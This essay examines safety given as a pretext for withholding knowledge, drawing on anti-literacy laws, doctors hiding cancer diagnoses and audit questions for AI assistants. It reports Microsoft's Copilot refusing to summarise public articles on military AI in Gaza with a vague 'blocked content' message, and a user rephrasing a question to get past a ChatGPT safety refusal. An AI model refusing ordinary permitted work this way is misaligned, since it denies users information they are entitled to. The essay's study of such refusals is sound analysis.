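# Safety as a pretext for withholding knowledge: historical cases and how to audit AI assistants

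## Safety as a reason for withholding knowledge, and what makes it a pretext

Rulers, legislators, doctors and officials have often kept knowledge from people and given safety as the reason. Sometimes the danger was real. Sometimes they used safety to hide another motive, such as avoiding a lawsuit, and sometimes they sincerely feared a harm that never came. AI companies now make similar decisions, largely in the name of safety, when they train assistants such as ChatGPT to decline certain requests and add filters that stop others. An auditor tries to find out which of an assistant's refusals really serve safety, and usually has only the refusal and any stated reason to start from.

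In *Silenced by Design* (2026), Kariema El Touny describes how Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, refused to summarise two texts about military AI in the Gaza war, citing blocked content. Both were free to read online. One was a +972 Magazine article about Lavender, a system that the magazine describes as directing Israeli bombing. The other was *Deadly Algorithms*, a report from the SETA Foundation, a think tank. When El Touny repeated the request before submitting her paper, Copilot refused again and gave no information about who had blocked the content or why until she pressed for more. She writes that the refusal "felt less like protection and more like censorship". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the material without a warning.

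### Four explanations for one refusal

She may be right, but at least four explanations fit what she saw.

Microsoft may have had a real hazard rule, meant to prevent harm from the content itself. El Touny interprets the block partly this way, since AI companies often treat war and human rights abuses as high-risk subjects. Both texts were already public, but that does not entirely rule out this explanation. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) describes an "attention hazard", in which pointing people to an especially potent idea can add risk even when the idea is in print. Still, it is hard to see how a summary of a magazine article would help anyone do harm.

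An over-cautious filter fits the case more easily. In a transparency note on the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft (2026) explains that several classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, check every prompt before any language model answers. Other classifiers check what the model writes. The note is later than El Touny's case, so Copilot may have worked differently then. But under that design, a block can come from a filter rather than the model, and a filter built to catch violence could easily block an article about bombing. In the workplace version, Microsoft filters out violent content by default but lets some users switch the filter off so that they can summarise or analyse such material for their jobs.

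Fear of liability would produce the same message. US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but El Touny points out that the shield may not cover a model that writes its own text. A company might therefore prefer a blunt refusal to the risk of a lawsuit. Microsoft's advice on blocked Copilot prompts lists copyright as one cause, alongside harmful or illegal requests, and a company's lawyers could worry that a summary of someone else's article raises a copyright problem.

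Political or commercial pressure is another possible explanation. Microsoft had a stake in the subject because it supplies Israel's defence ministry, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft confirms it provides cloud, artificial services to Israeli defence ministry*. Its workers protested against the sales, and the company answered that it had found no evidence of its products harming people in Gaza, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Says There's 'No Evidence' Its Azure and AI Models Have Harmed*. But Microsoft later cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli military over breaches of its terms, according to illuminem's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, which summarises an Associated Press report. That decision does not fit well with the idea that Microsoft was simply shielding a client, and no public evidence connects any of these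 dealings to the block.

The other three assistants' answers do not settle why Copilot refused. They show that no industry-wide rule covered the two texts, and that a determined reader could still get a summary despite Copilot's refusal. But they are consistent with the company behind Copilot having a more sensitive filter, a more cautious legal department or a customer to protect. Even the wording of a request can determine whether an assistant answers. In a small survey that El Touny ran, one user asked ChatGPT about a technical control in the US government's AI Action Plan, was refused on safety grounds, rephrased the question and got an answer.

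A paired-prompt test, in which the auditor sends requests that differ in only one feature, could separate these explanations. A crude violence filter should also stop equally graphic reports from other wars. A copyright rule should also stop long magazine articles about gardening. If the block were political, Copilot would refuse a non-graphic policy paper on Israel's use of AI but summarise a graphic one about another army. El Touny's second text was a partial test, but it shared both the war and the violence with the first, so it could not separate a political block from a violence filter. A single message also does not rule out the possibility that Copilot failed to open the material and never refused to summarise it.

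### Hazard, paternalism and pretext

A hazard-based restriction is a rule or practice that withholds knowledge on the stated grounds, which may be true or false, that its spread would cause harm. Bostrom calls the underlying danger an information hazard, which he defines as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition is very broad. It covers the risk to a job applicant from a rival who knows more, and the risk to a criminal from police who learn where he is. Bostrom's catalogue even includes embarrassment. Almost any secret therefore protects somebody from an information hazard, so a company needs more than the term to justify withholding knowledge. Bostrom lists the hazards without settling how they weigh against the benefits of knowledge, though he remarks that policies to restrict information "have often served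 special interests".

Paternalism is narrower. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives it three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the one who interferes does so only because they believe it will do the person good. He counts withholding information as a clear case of interference. An assistant that will not describe a drug overdose to a distressed user may be following a paternalistic rule, but a rule against explaining how to culture a pathogen is meant to protect third parties and needs a different defence. The word "only" makes sincerity part of the definition, so a doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare himself an awkward conversation is not a paternalist, even if he tells the family he did it for the patient's good.

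A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real one, given because people would not accept the real one. The papers of the US Atomic Energy Commission contain an unusually clear example. A 1947 memo, quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), called for secrecy over documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Meanwhile, officials told the public that secrecy should go no further than national security required, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*.

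Withholding knowledge because of an honest mistake can look like a pretext from outside. Many doctors in the mid-twentieth century hid cancer diagnoses because they expected the truth to crush their patients. They may have been wrong about the harm, and wrong to decide alone, but the reason they would have given a colleague was their real one. A sincere reason can also be unjust. Legislators in the American South who banned teaching enslaved people to read said openly that literacy encouraged revolt, and they believed it, so an auditor who looks only for lies would find nothing wrong with that law.

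Many restrictions serve both a real safety aim and another interest of the restrictor. European human rights law has a method for judging such cases. Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to use a permitted restriction for any purpose other than the permitted one. Under the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), judges ask whether a restriction had an ulterior purpose, whether it also had a legitimate one, and which was predominant. The last step comes from the 2017 judgment in *Merabishvili v. Georgia*. Strasbourg Observers (2017) explained that the court weighs all the circumstances as they change over time, including how reprehensible the hidden purpose is. Considering changes over time is also useful with AI. A company might install a filter after a real scare and keep it long after the scare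 has passed because it also protects the company from bad press.

### Sincere and justified are separate questions

Whether the restrictor meant the stated reason is one question. Whether the restriction is right is another, and the answers combine in four ways.

| | Restriction justified | Restriction not justified |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated reason sincere** | Newspapers that leave out the details of suicide methods | Doctors who hid cancer diagnoses from patients |
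| **Stated reason false** | No clear historical case of withheld knowledge | The US Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy about its plutonium experiments |

The gap in the table is probably there because officials who have a good reason for a restriction seldom need a bad one, and because few people investigate the motives behind a restriction that turns out well. A restriction can still be justified when the stated reason for it is insincere. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that a state can breach Article 18 even where the restriction, taken alone, violates no other right. Similarly, an AI company could block questions about growing pathogens only because it fears bad press, tell users that it is protecting the public, and still be right to block them. An auditor who proved the insincerity would have grounds to criticize the company's honesty, but not to call for lifting the block.

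Courts disagree about whether to examine motive. In *United States v. O'Brien*, the US Supreme Court declined to strike down a law because of its legislators' purpose, partly because it considered inquiries into purpose hazardous. Elena Kagan, later a justice of that court, argued in her 1996 article *Private Speech, Public Purpose* that courts applying American free-speech law still look for motive indirectly. Governments seldom announce that they want to censor a message, so courts examine how a law works "to flush out illicit motives", as The New York Times quoted her article. She was mainly describing the law, and did not claim that free speech should be concerned only with motive.

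For an auditor, too, it is more practical to examine what an assistant refuses than to look for evidence of motive. Internal memos like the one from 1947 tend to surface decades late, if ever, while anyone with an account can observe refusals. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), drafted by 22 organisations, covers effects as well as motives. It rejects any appeal to national security whose "real purpose or primary impact" lies elsewhere, such as in sparing officials embarrassment. It holds claims of public health and safety to at least the same standard. The principles were written for governments and do not bind Microsoft, but outsiders can still measure the impact of an assistant's refusals.

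### How an AI assistant withholds knowledge

Users could at least see Copilot's message. Companies can withhold knowledge through an assistant in several ways, listed here from easiest to hardest for users to notice.

- Refusal by the model. During training, developers show the model examples of good responses, and people or other models rank its answers, until it learns to decline certain requests. The user sees that it declined. The explanation it offers is another matter, since a model's account of its own refusals is unreliable.
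- Classifier block. A separate filter stops the request or the answer. The user sees an error or a stock phrase but can rarely tell which layer produced it, and may blame the model. In Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom assistants, a block by Microsoft ends in a "ContentFiltered" error and no response.
- Tiered access. Verified or approved users get fuller answers than the public. Microsoft's workplace filter is an example, because only people whose administrator has enabled the switch can see it. Everyone else can notice the block, but not that a colleague down the corridor gets the summary.
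- Vague or partial answer. The assistant replies and leaves something out. A user who does not already know the missing part will probably take the answer as complete. El Touny counts vague answers among refusals, yet she also recommends milder or partial answers as a kinder substitute for a flat no. Both positions make sense if the assistant says that it has left something out.
- Holding back a whole model. The company trains a model and releases it to nobody, or only to chosen partners. No message appears on anyone's screen, and the public learns of the model through an announcement or a leak.
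- Removing material from the training data. The assistant then does not know the fact, and its ignorance looks like any other gap. A user has practically no way to notice.

Removing facts from the training data also exposes a weakness in how researchers classify refusals. A taxonomy by von Recum and colleagues, as condensed by El Touny, divides refusals into "should not", for reasons of safety or policy, and "cannot", for lack of ability. Facts missing from the training data go under "cannot". But if a developer removed them on purpose, the inability results from a "should not" decision. Strictly defined, a refusal is a failure to give requested information because of a rule, training or a filter, not for lack of ability, so a count of refusals will miss both deleted knowledge and unreleased models.

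### The auditor's questions

An auditor can ask six questions about a restriction, in the order below. They are applied here to Copilot and the two texts on Gaza.

1. Whose safety does the rule protect? It might be a reader whom graphic images would upset, civilians or soldiers in the war, or Microsoft.
2. Is the harm real? Somebody would have to say what a summary of a published article does to anyone that the article has not already done.
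3. Does the rule match the harm? A rule is overinclusive when it blocks harmless material and underinclusive when it leaves equally harmful material free. If Copilot summarises equally bloody reporting on other wars, violence is not what the rule tracks.
4. Who is refused? An investigator at a firm that has enabled Microsoft's switch may get what a student at home does not.
5. Who gains? Microsoft avoids complaints, possible lawsuits and an awkward subject, whether or not it set the rule for that purpose.
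6. What are people told? El Touny was told "blocked content", and had to press for anything more.

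## Whose safety counts? Laws against teaching enslaved people to read

An auditor should begin by writing down four things about a restriction: the claimed harm, who would suffer it, who loses the knowledge, and whether those people had any say. Officials who appeal to safety often don't say whose safety they mean. A rule that keeps one group ignorant so that another can feel safe needs a much stronger justification than a rule meant to protect the people denied the knowledge.

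The laws against teaching enslaved Americans to read and write are a good case for practicing this step, because the legislators wrote down most of the answers.

### From a ban on writing to a ban on reading

The earliest of these laws, South Carolina's slave code of 1740, set a fine of £100 for teaching a slave to write or using one as a scribe, but it did not ban teaching slaves to read. It followed the Stono Rebellion of 1739, an uprising of enslaved Africans in which forty-four of them and twenty-one white people died. The code mentions only "great inconveniencies", which Monaghan (2000), in *Reading for the Enslaved, Writing for the Free*, explains were inconveniences to slaveholders. Enslaved people needed a signed pass to leave their owner's land, and anyone who could write could forge one.

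Reading was different because Protestants taught it for the sake of the Bible, and many believed that Christianity made people docile. Three years after the code, an Anglican clergyman opened a school in Charles Town where an enslaved teenager named Harry legally taught others to read. By 1746 the school had seventy pupils. Georgia copied South Carolina's rule in 1755 and in 1770 also banned teaching slaves to read handwriting, which would have kept them from reading their owners' letters but not print.

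From about 1820 slaveholders came to fear reading too, because they worried about gatherings of slaves and abolitionist literature arriving from the North. Virginia declared any school for enslaved people an unlawful assembly in 1819. In the autumn of 1829, David Walker, a free Black clothes dealer in Boston who had grown up in the South, published his *Appeal to the Coloured Citizens of the World*. He argued from the Bible and the Declaration of Independence that slavery had to end. He also urged free Black readers to spread education, and wrote that the very idea of it "scares our cruel oppressors almost to death". Sixty copies reached Savannah. That December Georgia's legislature banned the circulation of such papers and, in the same act, banned teaching any Black person, enslaved or free, to read or write. Other states followed, though Monaghan's survey shows that their laws varied a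 good deal.

| Law | What it stopped people teaching the enslaved | Did it cover free Black pupils? |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, 1740 | Writing | No |
| Georgia, 1770 | Writing, and reading handwriting | No |
| Georgia, 1829 | Reading and writing | Yes |
| Louisiana, 1830 | Reading and writing | No |
| North Carolina, 1830 | Reading and writing, but not arithmetic | No |
| Virginia, 1831 | Reading and writing, if a white teacher took pay | Yes, at any meeting for lessons |
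| Alabama, 1831 | Spelling, reading and writing | Yes |
| South Carolina, 1834 | Reading and writing | Yes |

Kentucky and Maryland never passed such a law.

Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and Virginia passed their bans before Nat Turner's revolt, which is often given as the cause. Turner, a devout and literate enslaved man, led the uprising in Virginia in August 1831, and it killed fifty-five white people. The Zinn Education Project's *April 7, 1831* dates Virginia's act to four months before the revolt. South Carolina's law of 1834 did respond to it. A Virginia judge later wrongly told a defendant that the state's first law on the subject came immediately after the uprising. An auditor should check such claims, because a frightening event makes a better justification for a rule than a pamphlet does.

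### North Carolina's act, clause by clause

ANCHOR, an online resource on North Carolina's history, reprints the act of 1830 and reports an earlier ban from 1818. But Monaghan found that as late as 1827 no state had a blanket ban on teaching slaves to read.

The legislators wrote in the preamble that teaching slaves to read and write tends "to excite dissatisfaction in their minds" and to produce rebellion, "to the manifest injury of the citizens of this state". From this, an auditor can fill in the first two entries on the sheet. The claimed harm is discontent followed by revolt, and the people who would suffer it are citizens, which enslaved people were not. The legislators expected slaves who could read to be less willing to remain slaves, and counted that as part of the harm. They did not claim that those slaves would be misled.

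The next clause forbids any free person to teach a slave to read or write, "the use of figures excepted". Arithmetic alone would not let anyone forge a pass or read Walker, so the exception fits the stated fear rather closely. Owners could probably also profit from workers who could count and measure. An auditor who checked only whether the ban was broader than the fear required would give the drafters credit for the exception.

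The act left a gap, because one person who could read could still read aloud to a whole plantation. Walker had asked people to read his pamphlet "or get some one to read it to them", according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *David Walker, An Appeal to the Coloured Citizens of the World, 1829*. A year after the act, the legislature banned Black people, enslaved or free, from preaching or teaching at prayer meetings where slaves of different families gathered.

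The penalties depended on who did the teaching. A white teacher faced a fine of $100 to $200, or prison. A free Black teacher faced twenty to thirty-nine lashes, and an enslaved teacher faced thirty-nine. The supposed danger was the same in each case, so safety does not explain the difference. NCpedia's *A Bill to Prevent All Persons from Teaching Slaves to Read* summarises the work of the historian Kirsten Fischer, who found that courts in this period were giving up whipping for white people but keeping it for Black people. She argues that this helped to divide poor white people from free people of colour.

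A companion act punished a first offence of bringing seditious publications into the state with a whipping and a year in prison, and a second with death, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *North Carolina Legislature Mandates Death Sentence for Repeated Dissemination of Anti-Slavery Pamphlet*. The authorities caught Jacob Cowan, a literate enslaved man, with 200 copies of the *Appeal*, and he was sold away to Alabama.

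The last entry on the sheet is whether the people denied the knowledge had a say. Enslaved people could not vote for the legislators. Under the state code reproduced in the Nat Turner Project's *An Act Concerning Slaves and Free Persons of Color*, an enslaved person who came before a higher court faced a jury of slave owners.

### Who was punished

Few white people stood trial for teaching Black pupils. The best-known exception is Margaret Douglass, a vest-maker and former slaveholder in Norfolk, Virginia, who told her story in *Educational Laws of Virginia* (1854). In June 1852 she and her daughter opened a school for free Black children, and soon had twenty-five pupils at three dollars a quarter. She knew she could not legally teach slaves but believed she could teach free children. Nearly all her pupils already went to the Sunday school at Christ's Church, where, she wrote, members of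 Norfolk's leading families taught from the same books.

In May 1853 two officers took Margaret Douglass's class to the mayor, who let everyone go. A grand jury charged Douglass anyway. She defended herself in court and called three men from the church as witnesses. None admitted to teaching anyone to read, though one, a lawyer, said that some of the Sunday pupils read very well and that he let them skip the hard words. The jury found her guilty and fined her one dollar, when the maximum was a hundred. In January 1854 Judge Richard Baker added a month in jail.

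A local newspaper called Margaret Douglass's prosecution the first such case in that court since the law passed. Nobody prosecuted the church's Sunday school. Douglass had every reason to make the church look as guilty as herself, but Judge Baker's published decision supports her suspicion that he sentenced her for more than the lessons. He complained of the "indiscreet freedom" with which she had spoken of her regard for Black people, and said that he would have given a man the full six months. A law that officials almost never enforce lets them choose whom to punish, and Baker punished her partly for her opinions. An auditor should record the cases in which a rule is enforced as well as what its text forbids.

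The courts hardly mattered for enslaved people, because an owner's objection was enough to stop them from being taught. Frederick Douglass (no relation of Margaret), who later escaped slavery and became a famous writer, was about eight when he went to live with the Auld family in Baltimore. Sophia Auld began teaching him to read. Her husband stopped the lessons and told her, in the boy's hearing, that teaching a slave was "unlawful, as well as unsafe" and would "forever unfit him to be a slave". Maryland had no such law, but Monaghan notes that enslaved people everywhere believed that learning to read was illegal, and that white people encouraged the belief. Auld's real objection was that reading would make the boy unfit for slavery. Douglass later wrote that from then on he understood "the pathway from slavery to freedom". He gave bread to white boys in the street in exchange for more lessons.

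### An honest fear with a real basis

Auld said at home roughly what North Carolina's legislators had put in print, so on the main point the laws were hardly a pretext.

The fear also had some basis. Turner and Walker were both readers. Frederick Douglass grew more determined to be free after reading a schoolbook dialogue in which a slave argues his master into releasing him. He learned to write partly in the hope of forging his own pass, though he eventually escaped with papers that a free Black sailor lent him and never used a forged pass. Of the 2,661 people whom owners in North Carolina advertised as runaways between 1775 and 1840, the advertisements described only 99, or 3.7%, as able to write their own passes. Owners may not have known about others, and presumably more of the runaways could read. Estimates of literacy among all enslaved people run from 5% to 10% and are little better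 than guesses, so we can't tell from these numbers how much more often literate people fled. Still, literacy helped people to resist slavery, as the legislators said.

Stronger evidence of that link would not have made the laws more just. If reading had doubled the chance that a slave would run away, the slaveholder would have lost something he had no right to keep. The best argument for the laws is that they also protected lives. Turner's men killed schoolchildren, and a child's life deserves protection whoever the parents are. The argument fails because slaveholders had created the danger by holding people in slavery and could have removed it by freeing them, but instead restricted the people they had wronged.

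A member of Virginia's lower house said in 1832 that if enslaved people lost even the capacity to see the light, they would be like beasts of the field, and "we should be safe". Abolitionist papers printed the speech, which reads more like an accusation than a boast, but in either case "we" meant white Virginians and not the people they enslaved.

### The claim that ignorance was good for the enslaved

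Some defenders said that the laws also served the enslaved. Judge Baker claimed that enslaved people "would have remained comfortable and happy" without northern agitators, that they could learn religion by ear, and that they had gained a great deal from living among Christians. Even if he and others believed this, the act was not paternalistic by Baker's own account. A paternalist acts only for the good of the person restricted, and Baker said that the legislature had passed the act "for the security and protection of their masters".

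We can also compare the claim of benefit with what Black people did when they had any choice. In 1723 an enslaved man in Virginia spent weeks of stolen time writing to the Bishop of London, asking for release from bondage and for children to go to school and learn to read the Bible. He left out his name because he feared being hanged. The founder of the Charles Town school reported that pupils' parents would gladly have paid for the teachers' keep, even if they had to "pinch it off their own Backs". When Margaret Douglass came out of the mayor's court in Norfolk, a crowd of parents and friends was waiting with money to pay whatever she owed. Others risked a whipping to learn in secret schools.

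This evidence shows that many enslaved people wanted to learn and did not regard their ignorance as a kindness. It does not prove that reading made them happier, and Walker and the North Carolina legislature agreed that it made them less contented. For an AI assistant, the equivalent evidence would come from the users it refuses, who can at least complain or switch to another product.

### Scanlon's argument about persuasion

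The case against these laws has so far depended on slavery being wrong. In *A theory of freedom of expression* (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon offered a way to reject some restrictions without deciding who is right about the subject.

1. A legitimate government has only those powers that citizens could recognise while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational.
2. People who regard themselves that way must consider themselves sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action. This is a modest condition, since they can still accept that the state may force them to obey the law.
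3. Such people know that they make mistakes. Even so, they could not let the state silence speakers to prevent mistaken beliefs, because the state would then control the evidence they judge by, including evidence about whether a law deserves obedience.
4. The state therefore may not use two kinds of harm to justify restricting expression. One is the harm of coming to hold a false belief. The other is harm done by people whom the expression merely persuaded that the act was worth doing.

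Scanlon called the conclusion the Millian principle, after John Stuart Mill. It excludes certain reasons for restricting speech but gives no kind of speech complete protection. Police may move a speaker because he is blocking traffic, but not because the crowd might come to agree with him. If the crowd then does something criminal, the state can punish the crime.

Scanlon also considered someone who wants to publish a simple recipe for making nerve gas at home, and he would let the state stop them. A recipe gives people the means to do something they may already want to do, whereas an argument gives them reasons to do it. Real cases of dangerous technical knowledge, such as work on pathogens, are much less clear-cut.

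Walker's *Appeal* is clearly protected under Scanlon's distinction, because any harm slaveholders feared from it would come from readers finding it convincing. The "dissatisfaction" in North Carolina's preamble is the same kind of effect. The distinction alone would not rule out the 1740 ban on writing, because a forged pass is a technical means of escape, useful to someone who has already decided to run. Scanlon's first premise would rule it out, because colonial legislators did not treat enslaved people as citizens, let alone equals, and so had no legitimate authority over them.

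### Objections, and Scanlon's change of mind

The line between reasons and means is not always clear. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* give the example of someone telling a bank robber that one bank has lax security. The tip is both a reason to choose that bank and practical help in robbing it. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, finds it notable that Scanlon had to do some "footwork" to keep the nerve-gas recipe out of his principle. An auditor can avoid part of the problem by asking whether the information would make someone who had already decided to do harm better able to do it. The bank tip and the recipe would, but Walker's reading of Genesis would not.

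The principle may also protect too much speech. Scanlon came to see that it is hard to reconcile with laws against deceptive advertising, which exist because false beliefs harm buyers. The same is true of libel law, for similar reasons.

Other critics doubt that the principle follows from autonomy. Stephen Darwall's *Contractualism, Root and Branch* asks why an autonomous person could not accept some censorship if it produced more good overall. Susan Brison, whose objection Godfrey-Smith discusses, asks why we should refuse to weigh harms and benefits for speech when we weigh them almost everywhere else. Scanlon's first version had no good answer to her question.

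In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), Scanlon called his earlier appeal to autonomy "mistaken" and "implausibly broad". He now starts from three sets of interests. Speakers want ways to express themselves, audiences want access to information and opinion, and everyone else benefits from living in a society where both can get what they need. He then asks whether giving the government a particular power would threaten those interests. A power to punish false advertising may not, but a power to ban political speech because it might mislead voters clearly does, since people have a strong interest in making up their own minds and governments have an obvious motive to abuse the power. Scanlon still accepts the old principle for public discourse, but he now bases it on which powers are dangerous rather than on autonomy.

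This revision answers the advertising objection and much of the demand for balancing. It also makes the principle less certain, because the principle now depends on judgements about how officials would use a power. The record of the anti-literacy laws supports Scanlon's suspicion of officials. Godfrey-Smith thinks Scanlon gave up too much, and defends a lighter version that gives special status to making up one's own mind but does not rely on the theory of legitimate government. He would also apply it to institutional rules and social norms, which makes it relevant to companies.

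### Two tests for an auditor

The history and the philosophy suggest two tests, and a restriction can pass one and fail the other.

An auditor should first ask whether the interest that the restriction protects is just. One test is to imagine that the protected party stops doing wrong, and see whether the danger remains. The danger from a nerve-gas recipe would remain, because the possible victims have done nothing to cause it. The danger that slaveholders feared from literacy would largely have ended with slavery. This test requires a moral judgement, which counting refusals cannot supply, and the auditor should state that judgement in the report.

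The other test is whether the harm would come about through persuasion or through technical means. A state that banned pamphlets against vaccination would be protecting a just interest, children's health, but it would do so by keeping parents from hearing an argument. The writing ban of 1740 had the opposite result on both tests, since it restricted a practical technique to protect an unjust interest.

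When an AI company's assistant declines to make an argument, the user can still look for it elsewhere. Even in 1972, Scanlon thought it "a long step" from his principle to a right to receive information. The fact that a harm would come about through persuasion is therefore a weaker objection to a company's refusal than to a state's censorship law. That objection grows stronger as people come to rely on a few assistants to make up their minds, and it applies directly to assistants that refuse political criticism. In the case of Copilot and the two texts on Gaza, a summary might upset some readers, but any other harm could come only through what they came to believe about the war. Microsoft would need a much stronger justification for refusing because of that kind of harm than for withholding a recipe.

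## Does the predicted harm occur? Doctors who withheld the truth

Doctors who hid cancer from their patients were at least trying to protect them. That aim is just, so the case for their silence depends mainly on the prediction that the truth would hurt the patient more than ignorance would. An auditor should restate such a prediction so that someone could measure whether it came true. The auditor's sheet already lists the claimed harm and the people who would suffer it. The restatement has to make the harm specific enough to count (a suicide, a month of depression, a refused operation), set a time within which it should appear, and include a comparison with similar people who did not get the knowledge.

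People who claim that the truth harmed a patient usually don't compare him with similar patients who weren't told. In his *Valedictory Address* (1858), the physician and poet Oliver Wendell Holmes told Harvard's medical graduates about a young man who had asked him to examine his chest and tell him the result. The man had kept back a letter in which his own doctor warned Holmes to tell him nothing. Holmes found advanced tuberculosis and, when the man asked, confirmed it. The man and his wife wailed and would not be comforted, and he died within six weeks. Holmes never doubted that "telling him the naked truth killed him before his time". But by his own account, he had found "death waiting at the door" before he told the man anything. To learn whether the truth had shortened the man's life, Holmes would have needed to know how long patients with equally advanced disease lived when nobody told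 them.

### From the Hippocratic texts to the surveys of doctors

The prediction that the truth will harm patients is very old. The Hippocratic treatise *Decorum* advises doctors to conceal most things from the patient, including his present and future condition, because many patients have got worse after hearing such news. Another text in the same collection, quoted by Colgan in *Hippocrates*, gives nearly the opposite advice. It tells the doctor to foretell the future "in the presence of the sick" so that people will have the confidence to entrust themselves to him. Neither passage mentions what the patient might want to know.

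The American Medical Association's *Code of Medical Ethics* of 1847 told doctors not to be "forward to make gloomy prognostications". The code gave two reasons. It said that a doctor who exaggerated the danger also exaggerated his part in the cure, as quacks did, and that a doctor's words could shorten a sick person's life. He should therefore warn the patient's friends in good time, but warn the patient only "if absolutely necessary", and preferably through somebody else. The code stayed much the same through several revisions until the association's *Principles of Medical Ethics* replaced it in 1957.

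By then several researchers had started asking doctors what they actually did. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* collects three of the early surveys. Novack, Plumer and colleagues reported the fourth in *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979).

| Survey | Doctors | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, 1953 | 442 | 31% always told patients the details of the diagnosis |
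| 1960 | 5,000 | 16% always told |
| Chicago, 1961 | 219 | 90% generally did not tell |
| A university hospital, 1977 | 264 | 97% preferred to tell |

Donald Oken, at Michael Reese Hospital, conducted the Chicago survey. Doctors of the period feared that the word "cancer" would shock patients and take away their hope, and even those who told patients their diagnosis often used a milder word. One of the Philadelphia doctors described a patient who had seemed well until he learned his diagnosis, then lost interest in life and declined steadily until he died. Most of the doctors Oken surveyed said they had learned their policy from experience. But their other answers suggested that they had started from emotional and personal convictions, according to Tomori, Angelos and Bennett in *Communication*. Oken concluded that their reasons had no scientific basis.

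Novack and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to 699 doctors sixteen years later. Only 264 replied, and they worked at a different hospital, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but a rise from about 10% to 97% is too large to be an accident of sampling. Both groups gave clinical experience as the main reason for their opposite policies, and the second group said they were even less likely than the first to let research change their minds.

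A doctor who never tells patients they have cancer doesn't see how patients respond to being told. He remembers the one who found out by accident and got worse, but has no other cases to compare. Similarly, if an AI company's assistant refuses every question of a certain kind, its staff can't learn from their own records what users would have done with the answers.

Most patients wanted the truth. In 1950 Kelly and Friesen asked 100 cancer patients and 100 patients without known cancer, and 89% of the first group and 82% of the second said they preferred to know. In polls between 1948 and 1962, only 60% to 64% of Americans clearly said that a person with cancer should be told, perhaps because people trusted themselves with bad news more than they trusted others. These figures don't show that the truth was harmless, but they do show that most patients were willing to take the risk.

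### Therapeutic privilege and its limits

When American courts began requiring doctors to tell patients about the risks of treatment, they made an exception called therapeutic privilege. It lets a doctor withhold information if disclosing it would upset the patient badly enough to cause medical harm. The outcomes of two well-known cases depended on what counts as such harm.

Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old clerk, became paralysed after a back operation and a fall from his hospital bed. His surgeon had not mentioned that the operation carried roughly a 1% risk of paralysis. The surgeon testified that such a warning might cause a bad psychological reaction and might put patients off surgery they needed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit accepted the first kind of reason in principle, for patients who would become too ill or distraught to decide rationally. It rejected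 the second, holding that a doctor may not stay silent "simply because divulgence might prompt the patient to forego therapy".

Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, faced a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during birth. Her obstetrician did not usually mention this risk because she thought most women told of it would ask for a caesarean, which she considered against their interests. The baby's shoulders stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. In *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant. The court kept an exception for information that would seriously damage the patient's health, and warned doctors not to abuse it.

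Both doctors were afraid of what the patient would choose. That fear cannot count as evidence of harm, because the patient was entitled to decide whether the operation or the caesarean was the better choice. An auditor can measure whether people who learn a fact panic, stop eating or hurt themselves. The claim that they will choose wrongly is of a different sort, similar to the complaint that a pamphlet might persuade its readers.

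*Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), by a President's Commission that the US Congress had asked to study medical ethics, shows how easily the exception could spread. When surveyed about why they most often withheld information, doctors named patients' inability to cope (34%), patients' inability to understand (28%) and the family's wishes (21%). Only 9% named effects on the patient's health, the one reason for which the law allowed the exception, though some who answered "inability to cope" may have had health in mind. Among doctors who held back bad news, 61% said they rarely or never did so at the patient's request.

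The commission also looked for the suicides and heart attacks described in medical anecdotes and found little documentation of them. It would have kept the privilege for a few patients, such as those already known to be suicidal or physically unable to withstand severe stress, with the burden of proof on the doctor. In 2006 the American Medical Association went further and rejected therapeutic privilege in its ethics policy, according to Relias Media's *AMA rejects therapeutic privilege, advises giving patients full story*.

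### Edward Clarke and the women graduates

Patients who do not know that they have cancer cannot contradict a doctor's prediction that they couldn't bear knowing. But women who went to college in the nineteenth century, despite doctors' warnings that it would ruin their health, could report what happened.

Edward Clarke, a former professor at Harvard Medical School, gave the best-known warning in *Sex in Education* (1873). He believed that a girl's body could not develop its reproductive system properly while her brain was hard at work, and that a girl who studied as boys did through her teens, without rest during her periods, risked chronic pain, nervous illness and sterility. He still wanted girls to be educated, but separately and with less work, which in practice would have kept them out of the colleges that were starting to admit them. His evidence was a handful of case histories, largely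 from medical practice, where he met the students who had fallen ill and not the ones who had stayed healthy.

In 1885 the Association of Collegiate Alumnae, an organisation of women graduates, published a reply, *Health Statistics of Women College Graduates*. The association had sent a questionnaire to 1,290 women and received 705 answers. About 78% of respondents said they were in good health. Roughly 60% said their health had not changed during college, 21% that it had improved and 20% that it had got worse. The association concluded that a college education did not in itself damage women's health.

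The survey could not prove that much. It included only graduates, so it missed students who broke down and went home before finishing. Women with poor health may never have applied, and nearly half of those who received the form did not return it. The women also judged their own health, often years later, and knew that opponents of women's colleges would cite a bad result. The answers also could not show whether the fifth whose health got worse would have gotten worse at home.

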